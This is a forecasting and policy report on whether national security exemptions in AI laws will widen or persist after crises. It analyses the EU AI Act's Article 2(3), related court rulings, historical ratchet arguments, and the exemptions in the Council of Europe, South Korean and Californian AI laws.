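# Will national security exemptions in AI law widen and outlast crises?

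## What a national security exemption is and how it could grow

A national security exemption, which lawyers also call a carve-out or an exclusion, is a rule that leaves defence or security uses, bodies or systems out of a law. Environmental and chemical statutes had such exemptions long before AI laws existed. Most AI laws now have one too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Critics fear that these exemptions will spread into ordinary policing and border control, and that any that governments add during a war or after a terrorist attack will remain after the danger has passed.

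### What an exemption does, and why states want one

Suppose a country passes a law on face recognition. Anyone who runs such a system in a public place must test it for errors, enter it in a public register and let an inspector examine it. Another article of the law exempts systems that serve only national security. If the city police and the intelligence service buy the same system from the same company, the police must meet all of these requirements and the intelligence service is exempt.

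The exemption gives the service no new authority. If its officers needed a warrant to film a private house before, they still need one. An emergency power, by contrast, is granted in response to a crisis and gives a government authority it would not ordinarily have, such as permission to hold a suspect for longer without charge.

Most of the difficult cases involve mixed uses. The police might borrow the service's cameras for a week to look for a suspected bomber, or the company might keep the images to improve its commercial product. Face recognition is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes, so the exemption's scope depends heavily on the word "only". If legislators removed that word, a police force could escape the register by pointing to one security operation a year.

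Governments have several reasons for wanting such a rule. In Europe, the one with the strongest legal basis is sovereignty, since the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, relies on this. It also cites the "operational needs" of security work and calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military uses (text as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Governments also need secrecy, because a public register would show a hostile service which cameras to avoid. They need speed too, because an officer with a photograph and one afternoon to act on it cannot wait for a three-month test. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003) give similar reasons for American judges' long habit of deferring to the executive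 in wartime.

These reasons support special treatment for security agencies more than they support a full exemption, because inspectors with security clearance and a non-public register would protect most secrets. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) finds the exemption in the Council of Europe's newer AI convention hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope.

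### Three routes of widening

An exemption or power widens when it comes to cover more uses, bodies or people. This is most visible when a legislature amends the law, for instance by adding the border guard to the exempt bodies in the face recognition law, because the amendment leaves a dated record that anyone can compare with the old version.

The scope of an exemption can change without any change to its wording if officials or courts interpret it differently. The term "national security" is open to this because EU member states share no common definition of it. The EU's Court of Justice defined it in 2020, in a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The court held that national security concerns the essential functions of the state and activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. A threat must be grave, and either present or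 foreseeable. The general, constant risk of crime and disorder is a matter of public security, where EU law applies more fully.

That line is harder to draw in police work than in a judgment. Vogiatzoglou observes that security services increasingly work with police forces and private companies, and expects some governments to stretch the exemption to cover border management. In the scandal over Pegasus, commercial spyware for phones, governments already invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight. Interpretation can also narrow an exemption, and the Court of Justice has generally read security exceptions strictly. But judges can rule only when someone brings a case, and people rarely sue over a system whose use is secret.

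The third way an exemption can grow is by being copied from one law to another, which is the easiest to miss because no existing text has to change. In their 2021 draft of an ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed EU law on electronic communications, member states included a broad exemption that covered private companies as well as public bodies. The draft stalled and never became law, but almost the same wording then went into the AI Act, and a similar exemption went into the Council of Europe's convention.

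### Sunset clauses and the five outcomes

Exemptions usually have no end date, whereas emergency powers often have a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature acts. English statutes contained sunset clauses by 1500, according to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). From 1689 Parliament passed a series of acts suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, each with an expiry date. Up to 1777 those acts lasted five months on average, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020), though Parliament could pass another when one expired.

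Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts. The difference matters because passing any law takes time and effort. In a debate over an import tax, Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, warned that without a sunset clause the president or a single house could block repeal. Extending a temporary power requires votes in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

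Alexander Hamilton made a related case in the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that urged ratification of the US Constitution. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Hamilton thought this would force legislators to reconsider the army and vote on it in front of their constituents, and would give the opposition a regular occasion to raise the alarm. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Legislators may pass a law more readily because it is temporary, and then scrutinize it less when it comes up for renewal. Molloy and colleagues similarly report that, in practice, sunset clauses help governments win votes for contentious measures and often fail to end them. Many laws also contain a review clause, which requires an assessment of how the law is working but does not by itself end the law.

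An expiry decision occurs each time a power reaches its sunset date and the legislature renews it, changes it or lets it end. Each decision has one of five outcomes. The table illustrates them with an invented power that lets police scan faces at railway stations for two years.

| Outcome | What happens to the power | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed | It ends | Police stop scanning |
| Renewed narrower | It continues with less reach or tighter conditions | Police need a judge's order for each operation |
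| Renewed unchanged | It continues with the same reach and a new end date | Police scan for two more years |
| Renewed wider | It continues and covers more uses, bodies or people | Police may scan at airports too |
| Made permanent | It continues with no end date | Police scan until the legislature repeals the power |

Real cases are messier than this, so counting them requires a few rules. A power that becomes permanent counts as permanent even if legislators narrow it in the same act, because it now continues unless they repeal it. A stopgap extension of a few weeks or months, passed to allow time for bargaining, counts as part of the decision that follows it. If a legislature lets a power end but passes a replacement that does the same job, the replacement's scope determines the outcome recorded. When several powers share an expiry date but have different outcomes, each is counted separately.

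One simple case is the US Sedition Act of 1798, which made certain criticism of the government a crime and expired on 3 March 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency.

### The ratchet claim

The best-known argument that crisis powers persist comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs. *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) traces the growth of the US federal government through the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to a summary by its publisher, the Independent Institute, national crises eroded the traditional barriers to government's growth and left legacies that long outlived them. Higgs argued that powers gained in a crisis shrink afterwards, but not to their earlier level, a pattern he called a ratchet.

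Higgs set a stricter condition than that, because governments also grow in quiet times. Let G(t) be the logarithm of the reach of government at time t, and let g be its steady growth rate before the crisis. If the crisis begins at time 1 and the retreat from it ends at time 4, there is a ratchet only if

G(4) > G(1) + g × (4 − 1),

and only if the gap stays open afterwards. The right-hand side is the level that government would have reached with no crisis at all. So a surviving emergency power is weak evidence of a ratchet if the legislature would soon have passed something like it anyway.

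The mechanism starts when a crisis makes people want immediate government action and accept less debate. Officials, who know more than the public about the threat, gain room to follow their own preferences. Their policies take money and sometimes lives, and citizens resist burdens they can easily see, such as taxes. Few people can add up the burden of conscription, price controls and compulsory priority for military orders, so officials use commands instead of purchases, and their authority grows.

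Much of this apparatus disappears when the crisis ends, but some survives in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, according to Econlib, an online economics library. New York City's rent controls, for instance, date from the Second World War. New agencies also acquire staff and clients who fight to keep them. Higgs thought this explanation true but insufficient, and put more weight on belief. People who have lived under controls find that elections still take place and that the direst warnings did not come true. Some have made careers in the new system. They come to tolerate what they first accepted as a temporary evil, so they enter the next crisis already used to those controls. Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall later extended the model to overlapping crises in work published by the Independent Institute. In their example, the United States began its nuclear weapons programme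 out of fear of Nazi Germany and then enlarged it out of fear of the Soviet Union.

Higgs was writing about control of the economy, but his argument extends fairly naturally to security exemptions. Secrecy hides a policy's burdens even better than price controls do, since nobody outside the agency can count the wrongful matches. His historical evidence does not test this extension, however.

### The case against the ratchet

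Posner and Vermeule attack a constitutional version of the ratchet claim, in which every emergency strips away some legal protection and leaves the executive permanently stronger. They object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets powers grow but stops them from shrinking. The theory also requires citizens to agree to each new power without foreseeing that it will stay. Posner and Vermeule argue that technological and demographic change explains the long growth of executive power more plausibly than repeated emergencies do, and that believers in the ratchet overlook the growth of individual rights during the same period. They add that a ratchet would not have to be bad, since the old state of affairs was sometimes worth abandoning.

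Five months later, in *Emergencies and Political Change*, a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) conceded that emergencies enlarge what is politically possible, often for the better. They credited the Civil War with emancipation and the Depression with social security, both lasting changes. But they still denied that such changes reliably strengthen the executive and weaken rights.

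Vermeule's *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (2008) examined three statutes: the September 2001 authorisation of military force, the USA PATRIOT Act and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006. In all three, the executive got substantially less new authority than it had requested. This is good evidence against the view that panicked legislatures grant whatever the executive asks for, though three statutes are a small sample. It is less relevant to the ratchet, which concerns how much of the new authority survives.

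The objection about the missing mechanism applies more to the constitutional version than to Higgs, who did offer one. But Higgs conceded that a shift in ideology is difficult to observe directly, which makes that part of his theory hard to refute. A simpler mechanism is that a power with no end date stays in force by default. Johnson makes a similar argument in *Permanent Emergency* (2026), attributing the durability of emergency regimes more to constitutional design than to failures of political will.

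Sunset clauses are a demanding test of the ratchet because a power that has one ends unless legislators act to renew it. If legislatures keep renewing such powers, something stronger than inertia is keeping them in force. The share of expiry decisions that end in renewal gives a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases. The sample is biased, though, because legislators tend to attach sunset clauses to the powers that worry them most, and those may be likelier to lapse than the average.

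### What would count as yes or no by 2030

The forecast covers December 2026 to 1 January 2030. It is about whether exemptions in AI law will widen, and whether additions that governments make in a crisis will outlast it. The answers could differ, so each question needs its own test.

The 2026 text of the AI Act is the fixed baseline for judging whether its exemption has been widened by amendment. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, exempts AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption counts as widened if an amendment in force by the closing date exempts a purpose, body or system that the 2026 text leaves under the Act, for example by deleting "exclusively" or adding border control. Unchanged or tighter wording does not count, nor does a delay that applies to civilian and security users alike. The same test applies separately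 to every other AI law or binding rule in force in December 2026.

This report counts an exemption as widened by interpretation only if a public document (a final judgment, official guidance, or a national law or decree) treats as exempt an activity that earlier readings considered covered by the law. Press reports of secret misuse would not be enough, so the test will miss some real widening.

Copying is scored separately, and the answer is yes if more than half of the general AI laws and treaties that legislatures or international bodies adopt in the period contain a defence or security exemption. Most AI laws already contain one, so a yes would be unsurprising and should not change a no on amendment or interpretation to a yes.

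The test for whether a measure lasts covers any AI exemption, or emergency power to use AI, that a government adds or widens while citing a war, an attack or another emergency. A measure with a sunset clause counts as lasting unless it lapses at its first expiry decision, so a narrower renewal counts as lasting but not as widening. A measure with no end date counts as lasting if it is still in force a year after the government declares the emergency over. If no measure reaches either point before 2030, the question stays open, because there would be no cases to show whether crisis powers lapse.

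## The European Union AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few practices and requires testing, documentation and registration for "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring, policing or border control. Article 2(3) exempts national security uses from all of these rules, including the bans. That exemption is the baseline for this forecast.

### Article 2(3), phrase by phrase

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the article's current text. The article's first sentence excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act and adds that the Act does not affect member states' competences in national security. This largely restates the EU treaties. But the sentence lacks the word "exclusively", which limits the rest of the article, so a government with a mixed-use system might prefer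 to rely on that sentence. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on that argument.

The next sentence contains the main exemption. It covers AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, supplied or used for security purposes, so the exemption depends on the activity, not the software.

"Exclusively" means that a system with any other purpose loses the exemption. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the one its provider (the company or body that develops it) states in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider's documents therefore largely determine how the Act treats a sale, though actual use still matters afterwards. The Act also defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security, so ordinary police work stays under the Act however serious the crime.

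The words "with or without modification" extend the exemption to ordinary commercial products that an army uses unaltered. Without those words, a regulator could argue that software designed for shops is not a military system.

Under recital 24, in the text that Mishcon de Reya publishes, a military or security system comes within the Act if someone uses it, "temporarily or permanently", for other purposes such as civilian uses, humanitarian work or law enforcement. Whoever puts the system to the new use is responsible for compliance. A product sold for both security and civilian purposes must comply, but the army's own use of it remains exempt. The recital is not binding by itself, but it follows closely from the phrase "in so far".

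The exemption holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The article's last sentence extends it to systems that run outside the EU if people in the EU use the output only for security. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) cites a lawyer for the conservative group in the European Parliament, who said that France could, for example, ask the Chinese government to take satellite pictures and sell France the data. The wording does seem to allow this, but the exemption only lifts the AI Act's duties and does not authorise surveillance. The journalists' account sometimes blurs this distinction.

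### How national security entered the text

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes but did not mention national security. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, added the national security exemption.

Slovenia chaired the Council in the second half of 2021. In October it asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. The resulting draft added national security to the exemption, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report from that November. The report justifies the addition by the treaty rule that recital 24 now cites, and does not name the governments that asked for it. But interior and justice ministers had discussed the proposal in July, and their officials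 attended a separate workshop on it in September, so security ministries were involved early.

Slovenia's draft preceded Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine by three months, so the war cannot have caused its wording. The wording came out of ordinary bargaining over sovereignty.

Civil society groups objected quickly. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that the draft left basic cases unclear. It was unclear whether the draft would exempt a product that a company developed for sale to armies without a government contract, or whether the exemption would cover peacekeeping and conflict prevention, which may involve no lethal force.

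The Council settled its position in November 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exemptions for military, defence and national security uses to the wishes of "a number of Member States". This version already contained "with or without modification" and "regardless of the type of entity", but it dropped "exclusively". According to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exemption "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. The wording France was defending was by then a year old. The documents show that France led the effort to keep the exemption, but not who first proposed it.

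Parliament resisted, and its June 2023 position kept the Commission's military-only exemption. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, warned in a text carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that under the Council's version even the ban on live face recognition would lapse whenever a state invoked national security. ECNL returned to the subject in *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), published by the digital rights network EDRi, and predicted a "huge regulatory gap".

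The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023. Spain, then chairing the Council, wanted to finish before the European elections and before Hungary took the chair in mid-2024. One official recalled that negotiators reached the bans at six in the morning, after a night of talks. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a Parliament source told Maggiore and colleagues about the national security wording. The loss was partial, because the final text restored the word "exclusively", and most of the limits on the exemption now depend on it.

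### The Court of Justice's 2020 rulings

On 6 October 2020, three years before those talks, the EU's Court of Justice decided two cases about how far governments can avoid EU law by invoking national security. In one, the British charity Privacy International challenged UK intelligence agencies' bulk collection of phone and internet records from telecoms operators. The other, La Quadrature du Net, concerned French and Belgian rules that required operators to store records of everyone's communications and locations. The governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because these measures protected national security.

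The court rejected this in both cases. When a state requires private companies to store or hand over data, EU law governs what the companies do. Vogiatzoglou summarises the rulings as limiting the exception to government activity that involves no private actor.

In the British case, the court also ruled out the general and indiscriminate transfer of data to the agencies. In La Quadrature du Net it accepted general storage, but only against a threat that meets its test for national security. The storage order must have a time limit and be open to review by a court or independent body, and the government may extend it if the threat persists. This time limit is close to a sunset clause on a national security claim. France responded with decrees that order storage for a year at a time, the first in October 2021 and the next in October 2022, so the limit has not ended the practice early.

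Vogiatzoglou argues that the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" conflicts with these rulings, which rank above the AI Act, and that a future judgment could cut the exemption back. However, the 2020 cases concerned a privacy law that already covered telecoms operators, and governments were trying to escape it. In the AI Act, the EU's legislators themselves chose to leave an area unregulated, which they are generally free to do. A ruling that strikes out the phrase therefore looks possible but not likely.

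The rulings may matter more for EU data protection law, because they limit that law's national security exemptions and so keep it applicable to many systems that the AI Act leaves out. If an intelligence service searches images that a private company collected, Vogiatzoglou notes, data protection rules and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker expects the AI Act's exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions protect the same rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less reassured. She told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually starts only after a violation, and that the people affected often lack the means to complain.

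### Police, borders and urgent cases

The AI Act applies to police and border agencies, but some of its duties do not apply to them or apply less strictly. These partial exceptions are a second way that exemptions could widen, because legislators could extend them without amending Article 2(3).

The most contested concerns real-time remote biometric identification, which means comparing the faces of passers-by with a database while the cameras are running. Article 5 bans police from doing this in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

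- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- locating suspects in 16 listed types of serious crime.

A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and a court or an independent authority must approve each operation in advance. In an urgent case, police may start at once and apply within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results. In November 2023 the ambassadors of France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of crimes, and Greece demanded that prisons and border zones fall outside the ban, according to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained.

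Terrorism appears both in this list and in the court's definition of national security. A government that wants to scan a crowd for a suspected bomber could therefore treat the operation as police work, with a judge's approval and a time limit, or as national security, with no duties under the Act. The ban also doesn't cover searches of stored footage, which the Act classifies as high-risk, or use by anyone other than the police and those acting for them.

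Article 46, which covers urgency more generally, is the closest thing in the Act to an emergency power. High-risk systems normally need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before use. For exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, a national regulator may let a system into service while the check is still under way. In a pressing case, police and civil protection agencies may start using a system without permission and request it during or after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. The regulator's permission ends when the assessment does, but the article sets no maximum number of days.

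Providers must enter most high-risk systems in a public EU database, but under Article 49(4), those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section, with less detail, that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not in police stations or at borders. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, adds that the EU's own large policing and migration databases are exempt until 2030.

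Police forces lobbied for some of these terms. In a document obtained by Statewatch, the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, credits its own work with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and on the publication of police systems. The group may be overstating its influence. But the Council's 2021 progress report shows that the draft that first exempted national security also extended the purposes for which police could use live identification and took crime analytics off the high-risk list.

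### What the 2026 amending law changed

The first chance to reopen the security exemption came quickly, on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists the main changes, and none concerns the exemption. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a marked-up copy of the draft, also shows Article 2(3) unaltered.

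The member states' ambassadors confirmed a deal with Parliament on 13 May 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July.

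The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rewrites two paragraphs of Article 2 and adds a third. The rewritten ones are paragraph 2, on products such as vehicles and aircraft that have their own safety laws, and paragraph 7, on data protection. The new paragraph 13 lets the Commission remove duties that duplicate those in other product laws. The regulation does not change Article 2(3), the rules on live biometric identification, the urgent derogation in Article 46 or the non-public register in Article 49(4).

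Besides changing dates, the amending law bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on abuse material has an exception where national law gives a defence, and the recitals mention authorities that generate such material to investigate crime. The new prohibition therefore included a police exception from the start, though a narrow one that is easy to justify.

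The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most police and border tools, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems in service before the new date need not comply unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Police forces thus gained 16 more months to acquire systems that need not meet the requirements until after this forecast closes. Hospitals and city councils have the same grace period, so the delay does not count as a widening of the security exemption.

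Legislators reopened the AI Act through the Omnibus while defence budgets were rising, and left its security exemption unchanged. This single case is weak evidence against quick widening by amendment, because nobody had put the exemption on the agenda, and governments had little reason to do so after winning nearly everything they wanted in 2023. In chemicals law, by contrast, the Commission proposed wider defence exemptions in 2025.

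### One classifier, three users

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied exclusively for defence. For example, a company that builds an image classifier to pick out lorries, rifles and people in drone footage, and supplies it only to an army, needs no conformity assessment or entry in the database, and its training data can remain classified.

A year later the army lends the classifier to a regional police force for two weeks, and officers use it to search photographs from a drug gang's phones for weapons. The Act applies from the first day of the loan, since this is law enforcement and even temporary use counts. The Act may require little in practice, because a tool that spots rifles in seized photographs is probably not high-risk. If the police added face matching to search stored images for a suspect, the system would become high-risk, with the full set of duties from December 2027.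 Using face matching to scan a street live would bring the system under the ban and its exceptions, which already apply.

The police would then have to show that a system built in secret meets civilian standards. The Omnibus might help them because it strengthened Article 25, which lets a body that turns a system into a high-risk one require documentation and technical access from the original provider. But it is unclear whether a company must comply if its original product was outside the Act.

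If the loan is for a counter-terrorism operation, the government could argue that the police are using the classifier exclusively for national security, and the type of entity makes no difference to the exemption. If there is a serious and foreseeable threat of an attack, this argument is plausible and the Act may not apply. The argument fails once officers also use the system for a burglary case.

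Finally, the company sells a version to a city, which uses it to count lorries and detect blocked roads. The Act applies because the company is now selling a product for a civilian purpose, so it has to meet the provider's duties itself. Few of those duties apply to simple counting. If the classifier became a safety component in managing road traffic, it would be high-risk, and the company would have to document training data that the army may not let it describe. The army's own copy would remain exempt.

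### Is the dual-use boundary a loophole?

Critics think the Act takes effect too late when military systems move into civilian use. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argues that once a military system reaches the civilian market, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or which assumptions they built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that the makers may have trained it on classified or biased data, or on data from people who never consented. Ajanovic also describes a steady demand to adapt security technology to other uses, such as using terrorist-detection tools against street activists.

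Public money makes the question more pressing. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, is spending €18 million on FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and €13.5 million on EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. The Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN and also sells AI for civilian infrastructure. The German company Hensoldt takes part in FaRADAI and also develops dual-use AI. No EU institution tracks what happens to such systems after a project ends.

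Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that this is a gap. The Act applies as soon as anyone uses a military system for civilian purposes, "even briefly". Until then, defence systems must meet procurement, certification and operational standards that Gambula calls "de facto mandatory". Gambula adds that national sovereignty rules out US-style central oversight by the EU, although member states can adopt common European defence standards.

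Commercial incentives also weaken the claim that there is a loophole. A vendor that wants to sell to both armies and police must either maintain two versions or make one that complies, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that building a separate system just to avoid the Act would pay. Cheverton's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, urges the security community to engage with civilian AI rules because they indirectly affect defence.

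Gambula has the better argument about the law's wording, since the Act applies as soon as a military system is put to civilian use. The critics have the stronger case on enforcement. A regulator has to learn that a transfer took place, and a police system would be listed in a register that the public cannot read. Defence certification tests whether a system works for soldiers, not whether it treats residents of a city fairly. Still, Besliu's article gives no example of an EU military system that entered civilian use and escaped the Act. Hensoldt told Besliu that neither its mission computers nor its military sensors had been deployed for civilian purposes.

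Member states can also close part of the gap themselves, because the Act does not limit how strictly they regulate their own security services. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025) presents recommendations from the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan for stricter national safeguards and more transparent oversight in Slovenia, whose Council presidency first drafted the national security exemption.

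## Other AI laws, treaties and bills

Within a year of the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act in March 2024, the Council of Europe and South Korea had each adopted an AI text with its own security exemption. California passed a law for developers of the most powerful models in 2025. Whether the exemption widened as it spread depends on a few words in each text, mainly those that set how closely a use must be tied to security and who decides this.

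### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention commits states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations.

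Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts defence completely. The drafters took the wording from the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which excludes defence from its remit, so the exemption did not come from the EU AI Act.

The convention's exemption for national security is new. A state need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The AI Act exempts a system on security grounds only if it serves security exclusively, whereas the convention seems to require only a connection. Suppose border guards use a traveller database every day and the intelligence service searches it once a week. The AI Act would apply to the guards' use, because border control is not national security. A government relying on the convention's wording alone could argue that the whole database relates to national security.

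The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty contradicts most of that argument. Under the report's reading, the exemption applies "only if and insofar" as an activity protects national security. The convention still covers dual-use systems when they are used for other purposes. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, provided that national security interests are "not at stake". But the government makes the first judgment about whether they are. The report is also not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, whereas the AI Act's main limit is a word in a binding article.

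The convention is stricter than the AI Act in two respects. A state may choose to apply it to its security services, since the exemption only removes the obligation to do so. The exemption is also granted on the understanding that security activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and, under the main human rights treaties, be necessary and proportionate.

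That condition repeats duties that states already had. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from the NGOs that work with the Council of Europe, starts from the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member must ratify before joining. An exempt agency is therefore still bound by that older treaty, but is not bound by what the new one adds, such as its articles on transparency and accountability for AI. Critics have called this a "blanket exemption", as in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, though the phrase fits defence better than national security.

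There is some evidence that the negotiators copied from the AI Act. The explanatory report extends the exemption to security activities "regardless of the type of entities" that carry them out, which is almost the AI Act's wording, and it lists the Act among the texts that negotiators took into account. But EU countries make up 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, and the European Commission took part in the negotiations, so the resemblance may only mean that the same governments made the same demand twice. If so, it is weaker evidence that the wording will spread to countries outside Europe.

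The wording has also changed in a later EU text. A recital on the EU's position in the convention's governing body, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention". The treaty does exclude defence, but it lets each state choose whether to apply it to national security activities. The recital cannot change the treaty, but officials who read only the recital might not realise that they have a choice.

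### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Article 4(2) exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security. A presidential decree designates the exempt systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*.

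This version keeps "exclusively", the strictest word in the EU exemption, and puts the executive in charge of applying it. A decree could make the exemption easier to check than the EU's, which depends largely on what a provider writes in its own documents. It could also make the exemption easier to widen, because a president can amend a decree without a vote in the Assembly. But "exclusively" still limits the exemption, so a decree that designated a system for both intelligence work and ordinary policing could be challenged.

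South Korea's exemption also excuses security agencies from less than the EU's does, because the Korean law is lighter. It bans no uses of AI and caps fines at 30 million won, about $21,000. Its heavier duties, such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping, apply to "high-impact" systems. These include systems that analyze faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations and arrests, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The law therefore covers police face recognition, as the EU's does.

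The exemption entered the bill late. APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights groups, report that a parliamentary committee added it at the request of the National Intelligence Service while merging 19 bills. This account comes from campaigners who opposed the provision, but the AI Act's national security exemption was also added during negotiations.

The timing also matters for the ratchet claim, because the exemption predates the martial law crisis. The committee finished merging the bills in November 2024. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December and lifted it within hours, and the Assembly passed the AI law three weeks later. The campaigners mention martial law because the army's part in it made them more worried about leaving military AI outside the law.

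The government and the Assembly answered that separate legislation should regulate defence and security AI. APC and Jinbonet wanted the general law to cover these systems until the Assembly passed special rules for them. The Act as passed exempts them however long the special rules take. On 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the main opposition party submitted a bill on defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). The bill deals with the defence sector, so even if it passes, it may not cover the intelligence service that reportedly asked for the exemption.

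None of the article headings of South Korea's AI law, as published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), mentions an expiry date. The same list shows that the law was amended twice before it took effect, in October 2025 and January 2026. Korean legislators are evidently willing to amend the law, so they could more plausibly widen its national security exemption that way than EU legislators could, because amending the EU AI Act requires agreement between Parliament and 27 governments.

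### California's frontier law and its successors

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, regulates companies that build frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using the models internally. These duties apply whoever the developer's customers are.

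An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists "lawful activity of the federal government" among the exemptions that amendments added to the bill. The wording is broader than that of any European exemption, since it does not mention security and covers the tax authority as well as the Pentagon, but the effect is much smaller. The committee lists it beside exemptions for certain kinds of risk, such as harm from information that is already public, so it appears to narrow the risks a developer must plan for while leaving the developer under the law. It also partly restates a constitutional limit, because a US state has little power over federal agencies.

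Elsewhere in SB 53, national security can justify secrecy but does not remove a duty. Developers may redact their published frameworks to protect it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials may pass those reports to the federal government or the legislature, but must first consider any risk to national security, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The state can therefore receive a report without publishing it.

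An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The amended bill removed that power and instead has the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature in an annual report. Changing the definition would therefore require a legislative vote.

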